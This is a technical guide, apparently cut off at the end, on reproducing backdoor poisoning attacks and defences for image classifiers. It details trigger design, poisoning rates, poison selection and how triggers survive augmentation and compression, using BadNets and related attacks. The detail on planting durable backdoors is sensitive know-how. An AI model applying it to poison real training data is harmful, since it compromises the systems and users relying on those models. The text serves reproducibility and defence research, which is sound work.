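# Reproducing backdoor attacks and defences in image classification: poisoned datasets, checkpoints and evaluation splits

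## The parts of a backdoor experiment

A backdoor attack on an image classifier plants a hidden rule in the model during training. The model still labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image carries a particular change, called the trigger, the classifier outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. A trigger can be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warp of the whole picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts backdoors among poisoning attacks, which it defines broadly as attacks during the training stage. The risk arises because people often download datasets and model files that nobody has verified, or hand the training to an outside platform, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *BackdoorBench*.

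Researchers study backdoor attacks by building a backdoored classifier, measuring how reliably the trigger works, and then checking whether a defence can find or remove the backdoor. Each step produces files, and anyone who wants to repeat the result needs either those files or exact instructions for recreating them.

A common small experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes of equal size, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner. The worked example in BackdoorBench, the open-source code behind the paper of that name, generates the same trigger. The target class is class 0, airplanes. The attacker picks 5% of the training images (2,500), pastes the square onto each and changes its label to "airplane". Training then proceeds as usual. Because all the altered images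 pair the square with the label "airplane", the model learns that link alongside the real classes. This attack, called BadNets, dates from 2017 and is one of the two earliest backdoor attacks.

Backdoor experiments measure two outcomes. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class, normally counted over images from the other classes. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and got 94.7% clean accuracy without poison. With BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 94.5% and ASR was 100%. At 0.3% (150 images), clean accuracy was 94.7% and ASR was still 100%, so testing on ordinary images alone would not reveal the backdoor.

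### The objects and their order

The example produces eight objects.

| Object | What it depends on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | The published dataset | 50,000 images, 5,000 per class |
| Poison index (the list of altered images) | Clean training set, poisoning rate, random seed | 2,500 image numbers |
| Poisoned training set | Clean training set, poison index, trigger, target class | 50,000 images, 2,500 of them with the patch and the label 0 |
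| Trained model | Poisoned training set, network architecture, training settings, random seed | One file of ResNet18 weights |
| Clean test set | The published dataset | 10,000 images, 1,000 per class |
| Triggered test set | Clean test set, trigger, target class | The 9,000 test images outside class 0, each with the patch |
| Defender's clean set | A source of trusted images | 2,500 images, if the defender gets 5% of the training data |
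| Defended model | Trained model or poisoned training set, defender's clean set, defence settings | A second file of weights |

A change early in the chain affects every later step. For example, rebuilding the poisoned training set with a different poison index changes the trained model and any model a defence produces from it. The poisoning rate does not determine the index, because a rate of 5% specifies that 2,500 images carry the patch but not which ones. In the extended version of *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) say this random choice causes the large fluctuation that researchers often see when they repeat an attack.

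The two test sets are kept separate from training and used only for measurement. *Getting Started*, the tutorial for another toolkit, BackdoorMBTI, has code for almost exactly this example. It builds the poisoned training set from the CIFAR-10 training images and the triggered test set from the test images, as separate objects that share a trigger file and a target class. Sharing these matters because a patch in the wrong corner of the test images can make a working backdoor look like a failed one.

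BackdoorBench saves the poisoned training data, the triggered test data and the model together in one folder, and its defence scripts take that folder's name as input. Each of its defence runs therefore starts from a particular attack run and inherits every choice made in it.

Papers describe the defender's clean set more loosely than any other part of the experiment. For defences based on fine-tuning (further training on clean images), Wu and colleagues use 5% of the training data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead assume a trusted set that was not used in training. A model usually fits its training images closely, so the same defence may behave differently on the two kinds of set.

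A careful experiment also needs a model trained the same way on the clean data, a control that the table leaves out. Without it, nobody can tell how much the backdoor reduced accuracy. Published baselines are a poor substitute because they differ. For CIFAR-10, *BackdoorBench* reported a normal clean accuracy of 93.90% in 2022 and 93.65% in 2024 with PreAct-ResNet18, while Tajalli and colleagues reported 94.7% with ResNet18, a close relative. A backdoored model at 93.7% would seem to have lost a full point compared with the 94.7% baseline and nothing compared with the 93.65% one.

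### Kinds of attack

The example is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its training label to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. NIST calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model because the attacker often doesn't control the labelling, as when antivirus tools label malware files that anyone can submit.

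The white square is identical on every image, but a sample-specific trigger has a different pixel pattern on each one because the attack computes the pattern from the image.

Attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker supplies altered data and someone else trains the model. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and can adjust the trigger and the model's weights together.

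These properties combine, as five attacks from the classification by Wu and colleagues illustrate.

| Attack | Label | Trigger | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | Dirty | Same on every image | Data |
| Blended (faint overlay) | Dirty | Same on every image | Data |
| SIG (wave pattern) | Clean | Same on every image | Data |
| SSBA (near-invisible pattern from a neural network) | Dirty | Sample-specific | Data |
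| WaNet (warp) | Dirty | Sample-specific | Data and training |

The last column determines which objects exist. For a data-poisoning attack, the attack code in *BackdoorBench* outputs a poisoned dataset that anyone can train on again. For a training-controlled attack, it outputs a backdoored model and the learned trigger, so saving the dataset doesn't preserve the whole attack. DFBA, one of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested, writes the backdoor into the model's weights and poisons no training images, so it has no poisoning rate or poison index.

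Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a single ranking of attack strength. On CIFAR-10, DFBA reached an attack success rate of 100%, and Grond, a clean-label attack, reached 92.9% at a 5% poisoning rate. These figures don't show which method is better, because the DFBA attacker edits the model directly, while Grond must keep the labels correct.

Papers differ in how they classify attacks. Tajalli and colleagues group WaNet with other attacks whose triggers are hard to see, and keep a separate family for attackers with more control over training or the model. *BackdoorBench* classifies WaNet as training-controlled. Someone comparing two WaNet results should therefore check what the attacker could do in each experiment.

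### Kinds of defence

Defences divide by when they act, and Wu and colleagues distinguish four stages.

Before training, the defender inspects the dataset and removes suspect images. The VDC method, for example, checks for images whose content does not match their label, which in the running example would be a photograph of a frog labelled "airplane". Clean-label attacks do not create this mismatch, because their poisoned images keep their correct labels.

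During training, the defender can allow for data that may be poisoned by changing the training procedure. Models usually fit poisoned images faster than clean ones, so anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates images whose loss (the training error) drops unusually early, then makes the model unlearn them.

After training, the defender has a model of doubtful origin and, usually, a small set of clean images. The defender can fine-tune the model's weights or prune it, which means switching off the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning, an early method, switches off neurons that clean images rarely activate.

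When the model is in use, the defender can check each incoming image without changing the weights. STRIP mixes the image with various clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. An image with a trigger tends to be classified as the target class whatever it is mixed with, so low uncertainty suggests a trigger. Other methods at this stage try to recover the correct class instead of rejecting the image.

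A defence like STRIP filters inputs and leaves the model unchanged, so the experimenter has to report how many triggered images it caught and how many clean ones it wrongly rejected. A fine-tuning defence changes the model itself, so the natural measures to report are clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning. Putting both kinds of defence in the same column of a table requires a convention for what counts as success.

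Some methods don't fit into a single stage. Activation clustering groups training images by the internal activations they produce in a trained model. In a backdoored model, the images with the target label fall into two clusters, and the method treats the smaller one as poison. It is meant to clean the dataset, but it needs a model already trained on the poisoned data. The 2024 *BackdoorBench* paper lists it as pre-training in its text and post-training in its table. For someone preparing a run, a list of the method's inputs is more useful than its stage name. Those inputs may be the poisoned training set, the trained model, clean images, or some combination.

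### Reruns and reimplementations

A rerun uses the authors' code and files. A reimplementation writes the method anew from its published description.

A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the code is correct. If the evaluation script wrongly counts airplanes as attack successes, a rerun will reproduce the mistake. A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence because it shows that the description is complete enough to work from and that the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of one codebase.

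A failed rerun is more informative than a failed reimplementation. When a rerun fails on the original files, the cause is usually concrete, such as a software version or an unrecorded seed. When a reimplementation fails, the method may be weak, the description may be incomplete, or the new code may have a bug, and the poor result is equally consistent with all three. Reruns are only possible when the original materials have been released, and Abad and colleagues found source code for about 80% of the 183 defence papers they surveyed.

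A rerun can also cover only part of the work. The *BackdoorBench* website provides the poisoned training data, the triggered test data and the model for each setting, so a reader can recompute a published ASR without training anything. This checks the measurement but not the attack itself. For several data-poisoning attacks, including SSBA, the BackdoorBench training scripts do not generate the poisoned images, because generation is slow, and the project provides them for download instead. Someone who trains on the downloaded SSBA images reruns the training but not the trigger generation.

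*BackdoorBench* contains its own implementations of other people's methods. Running its WaNet script therefore tests *BackdoorBench*'s version of the attack and provides less evidence about the original WaNet code.

### Why published results are hard to compare

In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues complained that researchers often tested new methods against few earlier ones, on few models and datasets. They suggested this was because the field moved quickly, settings varied (in their assumptions about the attacker, for example), and earlier work was difficult to implement or reproduce. By 2024 they described the consequences more strongly, as unfair comparisons and misleading or even false conclusions.

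Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had made much the same complaint in *TrojanZoo*, an earlier benchmark with 8 attacks and 14 defences. Their example was two attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, that had been evaluated with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, and on different datasets and networks, so nobody can tell from the results which is stronger. Both teams had an interest in making this complaint because they were offering benchmarks, but the differences between the two evaluations are documented.

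*BackdoorBench* provides one codebase and one protocol for every step from data preparation to evaluation. The 2022 version had 8 attacks, 9 defences and 8,000 evaluations. The 2024 preprint of the extended version, which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2025, had 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 attack-defence pairs.

Those three figures do not all describe the same set of experiments. A "pair" is one attack against one defence at one poisoning rate, on one dataset with one network. According to the evaluation section, the team ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four networks. In the January 2024 draft by Wu and colleagues, the figure of 11,492 refers to exactly those 12 attacks and 16 defences, so the main comparison leaves out half of the 32 defences in the codebase. Even this smaller set allows 15,360 combinations,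 about a quarter of which appear to be missing. This may be partly because three of the pruning defences need batch normalisation layers, which two of the four networks lack. The number of attacks and defences in the codebase also varies by version, and one copy of the project's front page lists 16 attacks and 28 defences. A citation of *BackdoorBench* is therefore of little use to someone repeating the work unless it includes the code version.

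*BackdoorBench* also includes only methods that are easy to implement and reproduce, and that are either classics or recent publications from leading venues. Wu and colleagues left out methods that involve several steps and rely on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because these have too many settings or give results that vary even when the settings stay the same. That is sensible for a shared codebase, but it means the benchmark is weighted towards methods that reproduce easily. A method may therefore be missing from the leaderboard without being weak, and methods elsewhere in the literature may be harder to reproduce than those in the benchmark.

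Inclusion in the benchmark also does not mean that a method is robust. When the team varied the main settings of the methods it had accepted, it found that most were sensitive to a few critical settings. For the pruning defences, for example, both clean accuracy and ASR depended strongly on how aggressively they pruned.

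## Building the poisoned training set

To build a poisoned training set, the experimenter takes a clean dataset and decides how many images to alter, which ones, what labels to give them and when to add the trigger. A paper may report only the poisoning rate, the trigger and the target class. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from those three facts has to guess the rest, and reasonable guesses lead to different datasets. The differences are easy to count in the running example, which has a white square on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

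### The rate and its denominator

Papers use different denominators for the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, so a 5% rate on CIFAR-10 means 2,500 poisoned images. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, divide by the size of the target class. If the target class were airplane, which has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a 5% rate would mean 250 poisoned images.

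Truong and colleagues also convert their rate into an "effective" rate over the whole training set, but their printed formula does not match their results. Their table for one dataset lists 4,003 training photographs of flowers. The 71 poisoned images labelled "daisy" are 1.8% of that total, which is the rate in the table, but the formula divides by the 3,293 photographs outside the daisy class, which gives 2.2%.

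A given percentage of one class is a smaller share of the whole dataset when there are more classes. As Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, an attacker who poisons 10% of one class in ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, has altered only 0.01% of the data. Clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the training set, because they alter only images from the target class, such as airplanes, and each class makes up 10% of the set.

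Some attacks also put a trigger on cover samples, which keep their true labels, and a quoted poisoning rate may or may not include them. Abad and colleagues write that WaNet warps 10% of the images as poison and another 20% as covers, but their table of published settings lists WaNet's poisoning rate as 0.2.

Stating the number of poisoned images avoids most of this confusion. The code in BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack* accepts either a fraction or an exact count. An exact count also prevents rounding differences. The code in *Source code for secmlt.adv.poisoning.base_data_poisoning*, from the security testing library SecML-Torch, multiplies the rate by the dataset size and drops the decimals. For GTSRB, a set of 39,209 training photographs of traffic signs, a 10% rate then gives 3,920 images, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives 3,921. One image will hardly affect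 the attack, but two datasets that should be identical will fail a file comparison.

### Replacing, appending and relabelling

Suppose the experimenter draws 2,500 images at random from all ten classes, adds the square to each and replaces the originals with the altered copies. About 250 of the images (usually between 220 and 280) will already be airplanes, so only about 2,250 labels change. If the experimenter draws only from the other nine classes, all 2,500 labels change.

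If the experimenter instead appends 2,500 patched copies and leaves the originals unchanged, the dataset grows to 52,500 images and the true poisoning rate falls to 4.76%. Reaching a true 5% would take 2,632 copies. Appending also keeps the original of each patched image in the training set, so the same frog image, for example, appears once without the square under the label "frog" and once with it under the label "airplane".

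Truong and colleagues used a hybrid of the two. They replaced images in the target class with poisoned copies of images from other classes, and left the originals in their own classes with their true labels. Every class keeps its original size, so a change in class sizes can't explain the results. However, the target class loses clean images.

| Method, with 2,500 poisoned images | Total images | True rate | Images with a false label | Target class afterwards | Untouched twins |
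|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, drawing from all classes | 50,000 | 5% | About 2,250 | About 7,250, of which 4,750 clean | 0 |
| Replace, drawing from the other classes | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 7,500, of which 5,000 clean | 0 |
| Append, drawing from the other classes | 52,500 | 4.76% | 2,500 | 7,500, of which 5,000 clean | 2,500 |
| Exchange for target-class images | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 5,000, of which 2,500 clean | 2,500 |

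These differences could affect the attack. The model learns little about the patch from a patched airplane, because it can already predict the label from the airplane itself. This may be why Truong and colleagues saw higher attack success in preliminary runs when they left target-class images out of the draw. Twins should make the model more likely to use the patch, since only the patch distinguishes the two copies, but measuring that effect would require a separate experiment. Appending also lengthens training slightly, from 390 to 410 full batches of 128 images per pass through the data.

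A paper's formula may not show whether its code replaced clean images with poisoned ones or appended the poisoned ones to the dataset. Abad and colleagues say they replaced clean images with their poisoned counterparts to keep the dataset the same size. However, their training formula sums the loss over all the original images and the poisoned ones, which corresponds to appending.

SecML-Torch and BackdoorBench both replace images in place. SecML-Torch picks from all images, including those already in the target class, so only about 2,250 of the 2,500 labels change in the running example. The BackdoorBench tutorial passes the labels and the poisoning rate to a separate function and doesn't specify whether that function can pick target-class images. This can be checked after a run because the dataset class in BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* stores each altered image with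 both its new and original labels. About 250 of the 2,500 original labels will be airplane, the target class, if the function picked from all classes, and none will be if it excluded the target class.

The label rule also needs stating. The running example is "all-to-one": every triggered image gets the same label. BackdoorBench also has an "all-to-all" rule, in which each triggered image usually gets the label of the next class, so there is no single target class and the class sizes barely change. Truong and colleagues also ran "one-to-one" attacks, in which all the poisoned images come from a single source class. On CIFAR-10, taking 2,500 images from one class would use half of that class.

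Code that changes labels is worth checking directly. BackdoorMBTI's *Poison Dataset Wrapper* describes a function that adds noise by giving non-poisoned images a random incorrect label. The function adds a random whole number, from 1 up to the number of classes, to the original label and wraps around after the last class. If the code uses Python's standard `random.randint`, which includes its upper limit, about one in ten of the "incorrect" labels in a ten-class dataset is correct, because adding 10 returns the original label.

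### The same percentage on different datasets

A poisoning rate that looks moderate on CIFAR-10 can be extreme on a dataset with more classes. In the running example, a 5% rate increases the target class by half, from 5,000 images to 7,500. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but only 500 per class, so adding 2,500 relabelled images makes the target class six times its normal size. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so a 5% rate adds 5,000 images to a class of 500 and makes it eleven times as large.

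Wu and colleagues used the same five rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on all three datasets and GTSRB. If the target class is very large, a model might favour it even when no trigger is present. An experimenter can check for this by counting the clean test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

Dataset size may also matter when the number of classes stays the same. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. They picked the classes and images at random in each trial. They tested two backdoor attacks and two "triggerless" attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image.

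Both backdoor attacks were clean-label. One, CLBD, slightly distorts images so that their class is harder to recognise, then adds a patch. The other, HTBD, hides the trigger by faintly altering images until their features inside a network resemble those of a patched image. The table gives success rates for both, with convex polytope, one of the triggerless attacks, for comparison.

| Training images | Poisoned images | CLBD | HTBD | Convex polytope (triggerless) |
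|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5.9% | 26% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 9.8% | 50% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4.0% | 56% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% | 26% |

At the same nominal poisoning rate, CLBD failed almost completely on a dataset of 5,000 images and succeeded almost completely on one of 50,000, while convex polytope became less effective on the larger dataset. Convex polytope would therefore rank far above CLBD on the smaller dataset and below it on the larger one. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that using the same poisoning percentage does not make results from datasets of different sizes comparable.

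The individual figures are less precise than they look. The paper describes its results as averages over 100 trials, but the error margins for CLBD and convex polytope in this experiment imply about 50. The margins are up to 7 percentage points, far too small to explain the main trends.

The numbers of poisoned and clean images rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects on those trends. The CLBD victim networks were also trained from scratch, and a network trained on 500 images classifies poorly even without poisoning. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test in a common setting, using a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and training only its final layer, CLBD never exceeded 5% and HTBD never exceeded 10% at any size. The steep rise for CLBD is therefore specific to its original setting.

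The result may not transfer to dirty-label attacks, since 150 poisoned images were enough for BadNets in tests by Tajalli and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested five poisoning rates, but changing the rate on a fixed dataset changes both the number and the percentage of poisoned images, so their tests can't separate the two effects. It is safest to report the number, the percentage and the size of the training set.

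### Which images the experimenter picks

Two experimenters who agree on all of this will still poison different images unless they share a poison index. Wu and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They first trained a model on the whole clean dataset and recorded how confident it was about every class for every training image. They then compared four ways of picking images to poison:

- random selection
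- least confidence, which picks the images whose true class gets the lowest confidence
- maximum entropy, which picks the images for which the model spreads its confidence most evenly over the classes
- minimum margin, which picks the images with the smallest gap between the two highest-scoring classes.

The test covered CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, one network (PreAct-ResNet18), poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, and four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LF, which uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern. At 10%, most of the selection methods performed similarly. At 1%, random selection and minimum margin generally beat least confidence and maximum entropy, so choosing the images that the model found hardest by those last two measures did not help. Wu and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a method that is stronger and more stable than random selection.

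Other researchers have reported clear gains from selection. According to *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), several earlier methods matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images. In the running example, that would mean 1,175 to 1,875 images instead of 2,500. These methods run a trial backdoor attack to estimate how much each image contributes, so their selections depend closely on that attack. The four methods Wu and colleagues compared use no information about the trigger, which could explain why the results differ.

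The poison index matters most at low poisoning rates. If a paper reports a result at 1% or below without its index, a reproduction may get a different attack success rate. Experimenters can measure this effect by repeating the run with several indexes, provided that they separate it from the variation between training seeds.

### Poisoning once or in every batch

The running example alters 2,500 images before training starts, and the model trains on those same images in every epoch (one pass through the training data). BackdoorBench handles data-poisoning attacks this way too, going through the index once to create and store the altered images.

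Other code, including SecML-Torch and the fast data-loading library FFCV, keeps the index fixed but adds the trigger each time the training loop requests an image. This produces the same poisoned images as creating them once if the trigger is a fixed white square, but not if it has a random element. Truong and colleagues, for example, tested a square placed at a random position. The square stays in the same place in each image throughout training if the experimenter creates the images once, but moves from epoch to epoch if the code adds it on every request.

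Training-controlled attacks often choose new images to poison in each batch, the small group of images that the model processes in one step. This changes what the poisoning rate means. At a rate of 5% with 50,000 training images, the model sees 2,500 triggered images per epoch, or 250,000 over 100 epochs, whether the selection is fixed or fresh. But fresh selection spreads the trigger over many more distinct images than the 2,500 that a fixed selection reuses every epoch.

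| | Poisoned once | Poisoned afresh in each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images poisoned after 1 epoch | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| After 10 epochs | 2,500 | About 20,100 |
| After 100 epochs | 2,500 | About 49,700 |
| Times the model sees each one with the trigger | 100 | About 5 |
| The same image without the trigger | Never | In most epochs |

The figures in the right-hand column follow from simple probability. With per-batch poisoning, an image has a 95% chance of not being poisoned in any one epoch, so its chance of never being poisoned in 100 epochs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Nearly every image therefore appears at least once with the trigger, and many times without it and with its true label.

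Small batches also distort the poisoning rate. In a batch of 128 images, 5% is 6.4. Code that rounds down poisons 6 images, for a true rate of 4.7%. At a nominal 0.5%, the same code would poison none.

Comparing BadNets with a per-batch attack "at 5%" matches the number of triggered images the model sees, but not the number of distinct images the attacker alters. BackdoorBench also allows a per-batch attack to run without saving a poisoned training set, and a defence that needs one then cannot be used. To make such a run repeatable, the experimenter has to log the choices made in every batch or save the exact code and all of its random states.

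### Where the trigger goes in the image pipeline

Training code rarely passes a stored image to the model unchanged. It may resize the image, crop it at random, flip it, convert the pixel values to fractions and normalise them. The random steps, called augmentation, give the model more varied examples. A trigger added before these steps goes through all of them, while one added afterwards reaches the model intact.

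BackdoorBench loads the images without transformations, adds the trigger and only then applies the training transformations. SecML-Torch adds the trigger to whatever image the underlying dataset returns, so if the user has attached random crops and flips to that dataset, as is common in PyTorch, the trigger comes after them. The same index and trigger file can therefore produce different training images in the two libraries. FFCV works on raw pixel arrays, so its trigger must come before the conversion and normalisation, but the user can place it before or after a crop.

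**Cropping and flipping.** A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel black border to every side, cuts out a random 32 by 32 area and flips the result horizontally half the time. There are 81 equally likely crops. If the white square was added to the bottom-right corner before this step, 25 crops show all of it, 24 show part of it and 32 remove it completely. Only one crop leaves the square where it was, and the flip then moves it to the left half the time, so it stays in its original position in fewer than 1% of cases. In about 40% of cases, the model trains on an image of, say, a frog or a truck that has the label "airplane" but no square.

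This arithmetic fits an odd result from Wu and colleagues. With BadNets, models sometimes learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, even though the attack eventually reached a high success rate. The team suggests that the patch is too small to withstand augmentation. Anti-backdoor learning looks for images that the model learns early, so it could miss BadNets, but it might catch the attack if the same trigger were added after augmentation.

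Flips may also explain which other positions activate the backdoor. When Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch in one top corner, a patch in the other top corner could also trigger the model, but patches in the bottom corners could not. Random horizontal flips would produce this pattern because they would put the patch in both top corners during training. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, which would make sense if that training recipe had no flips. Wu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it could be checked against the training settings.

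Augmentation can weaken triggers much more when they depend on exact pixel values. After Schwarzschild and colleagues added random crops and flips to training, HTBD's success rate fell from 69% to 11% and CLBD's from 86% to 1%. The HTBD models already used normalisation, so augmentation was the only change. For CLBD, the team added normalisation at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

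An attacker who only supplies image files cannot add a trigger after augmentation, because augmentation happens later on someone else's computer. An experiment that adds the trigger after augmentation therefore gives the attacker some control over the training code, and its results don't belong in a comparison of data-poisoning attacks.

**Resizing.** Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 128 by 128 to suit their networks. A 3 by 3 square added before such a step grows to about 12 by 12 and covers 0.9% of the image, while one added afterwards covers only 0.05%. That difference could decide whether the attack works. In one of their settings, with a black square on 1% of the images, increasing the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. If a photograph 224 pixels wide is shrunk to 32, a 3 by 3 square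 already on it becomes less than half a pixel wide and leaves only a slight change in brightness. Giving the square's size as a percentage of the image's width, as Abad and colleagues do, removes much of the ambiguity.

Stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. PyTorch's standard conversion turns them into fractions from 0 to 1, so white becomes 1. The example in the BackdoorMBTI tutorial applies this conversion when it loads CIFAR-10. A trigger function that writes 255 into a converted image creates a patch 255 times brighter than white, which no real image file could contain.

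Normalisation then subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by the channel's spread. For red in CIFAR-10, the average is about 0.491 and the spread about 0.247, so a white pixel becomes roughly 2.06. If the code adds the trigger after this step by setting its pixels to 1, the patch is light grey (about 188 on the original scale). The attack may still work when the test images get the same grey patch, but the patch will no longer match a description of it as white, and inspecting the trigger file won't show the difference.

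### File formats and faint triggers

Saving a poisoned image may erase a faint overlay, although a white square survives almost any file format. Ordinary image files store brightness levels as whole numbers, so any fraction is lost. BackdoorBench saves its poisoned images as PNG files, which preserve whole numbers exactly, but it first converts the arrays to 8-bit integers by dropping the decimals instead of rounding.

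Whether blended pixel values are rounded or have their decimals dropped can matter when the overlay is faint. An overlay with opacity α changes a pixel to (1 − α) times its old value plus α times the overlay's value. At an opacity of 0.01, the lowest that Wu and colleagues tested, a pixel of 100 becomes 100.4 where the overlay's value is 140 and 99.6 where it is 60. Rounding to the nearest number gives 100 in both places, so the trigger vanishes. Dropping the decimals gives 100 and 99, so the bright parts of the overlay vanish and the dark parts make the image a full level darker. At an opacity of 0.1, the results are 104 and 96, which both methods preserve.

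If the experimenter saves the poisoned training images but adds the trigger to the test images in memory, without rounding, the two sets carry slightly different triggers. Passing both sets through the same save-and-load step removes this difference.

Converting to 8-bit integers can also go wrong in more visible ways. If the array holds fractions from 0 to 1, dropping the decimals turns almost every pixel to 0, so the image comes out black. If a strong overlay pushes a value above 255, the conversion can produce a meaningless number. FFCV avoids this by clipping values to the range 0 to 255 after adding the trigger.

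JPEG is riskier than PNG because it discards detail. It divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, rounding the finest waves most coarsely. At a common quality setting of 75, the standard table rounds the finest brightness wave to multiples of 50. A trigger made from that wave with a height of one brightness level changes the wave's strength by only about 4, so the rounded value usually stays the same and the trigger disappears. Smooth, broad patterns survive better, and a white square also survives, though its edges blur into the surrounding block.

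Saving only the poisoned images as JPEGs would give them compression marks that the clean images lack, and the model might learn to recognise those marks instead of the trigger. The attack could then fail on test images that were never saved as JPEGs, or appear to work on JPEG test images because of the compression marks. CIFAR-10 comes as raw pixel values, so there is no need to use JPEG. For faint perturbations, the code in *label consistent attacks pytorch* writes the altered dataset to an .npz file, a NumPy format that stores arrays without loss.

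### What to store

Recording the random seed is less reliable than saving the poison index, because the same seed selects different images if the code uses another random-number library, makes an extra random call beforehand or loads the images in another order. BackdoorMBTI derives its index from the poisoning rate and the seed, but it can also save and reload the finished poisoned dataset. BackdoorBench saves the index and the altered images but not the clean ones, so its saved files also require the right copy of CIFAR-10.

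A modest set of files is enough to rebuild the training set or to find out where a second version departs from it:

- **Poison index:** the image numbers, with each image's original and new label. For per-batch attacks, a log of the choices in each batch.
- **Seed:** the value, the function that used it and the library versions.
- **Trigger file:** the patch or overlay itself, with its position, opacity and number scale, and the code that adds it.
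- **Hashes:** short fingerprints of the clean dataset, the trigger and the poisoned dataset. Computing them from the decoded pixels is safer than using the image files, because two PNG files can differ in their bytes and still contain the same picture.
- **Sample images:** five or ten poisoned images, each saved before the trigger, after the trigger and after all the training transformations.

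## Recreating fixed triggers: BadNets, blended images and Trojan patches

A fixed trigger is the same on every image, so one small file can hold it. BadNets, Blended and Trojan are well-known attacks of this kind, and BackdoorBench includes all three. Code that uses these names may run a different experiment from the one in the original paper, even though these look like the easiest attacks to recreate.

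### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried the attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor.

BadNets poisons the training set by copying a random share of the images, adding the trigger to the copies and appending them with new labels. This share is a fraction of the original set, so poisoned images make up a slightly smaller fraction of the enlarged set. BadNets then retrains the network on the enlarged set. In some runs, the learning rate and batch size had to change for the training error to converge, which the threat model allows because the attacker runs the training.

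BadNets uses two label rules for MNIST. The "single target" attack relabels triggered images of one digit as another digit, and the paper tests all 90 ordered pairs. The all-to-all attack relabels triggered images of every digit as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0.

Both attacks worked. In the single-target runs, the network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In the all-to-all run, it failed on 0.56%, close to the clean network's error of 0.50%. Similar rates are expected because the network has to recognise a digit before it can shift the label by one.

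Gu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. They scaled each trigger to the size of the sign in the photograph, so the trigger's size in pixels varied. With each trigger, the detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

The common CIFAR-10 version, a white 3 by 3 square with one target class, therefore departs from the original in several ways.

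| Setting | Original on MNIST | Running example on CIFAR-10 | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One pixel or a small pattern | 3 by 3 square | Too small a patch gives normal clean accuracy but low attack success |
| Position | Bottom right | Rows and columns 29 to 31, counting from 0 | The attack works on the poisoned training images but not on the test images |
| Colour | Bright, on a corner that is always dark | White, on any background | Failures cluster in photographs with pale corners |
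| Labels | One digit to another, or every digit shifted by one | Every class to class 0 | A perfect all-to-all model scores 11% if the script counts only class 0 |
| Insertion | Appended copies | Replacements | The training set has the wrong number of images |

If the code swaps the row and column coordinates, the error can go unnoticed for a long time because a patch in the bottom-right corner of a square image stays where it is. The error becomes visible only when someone moves the patch to the top right and it lands in the bottom left.

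When attack success is low, a useful first step is to run the trained model on the poisoned training images, exactly as saved. If the model gives them the target label, it has fitted the poisoned data, and the test trigger probably differs from the training trigger. Otherwise, the fault is in the dataset or the training.

### How much the patch settings matter

Patch sizes are easy to misread because some papers give them in pixels and others as a percentage of the image's width or area. A 3 by 3 pixel square on a CIFAR-10 image covers 9.4% of the width but 0.9% of the area.

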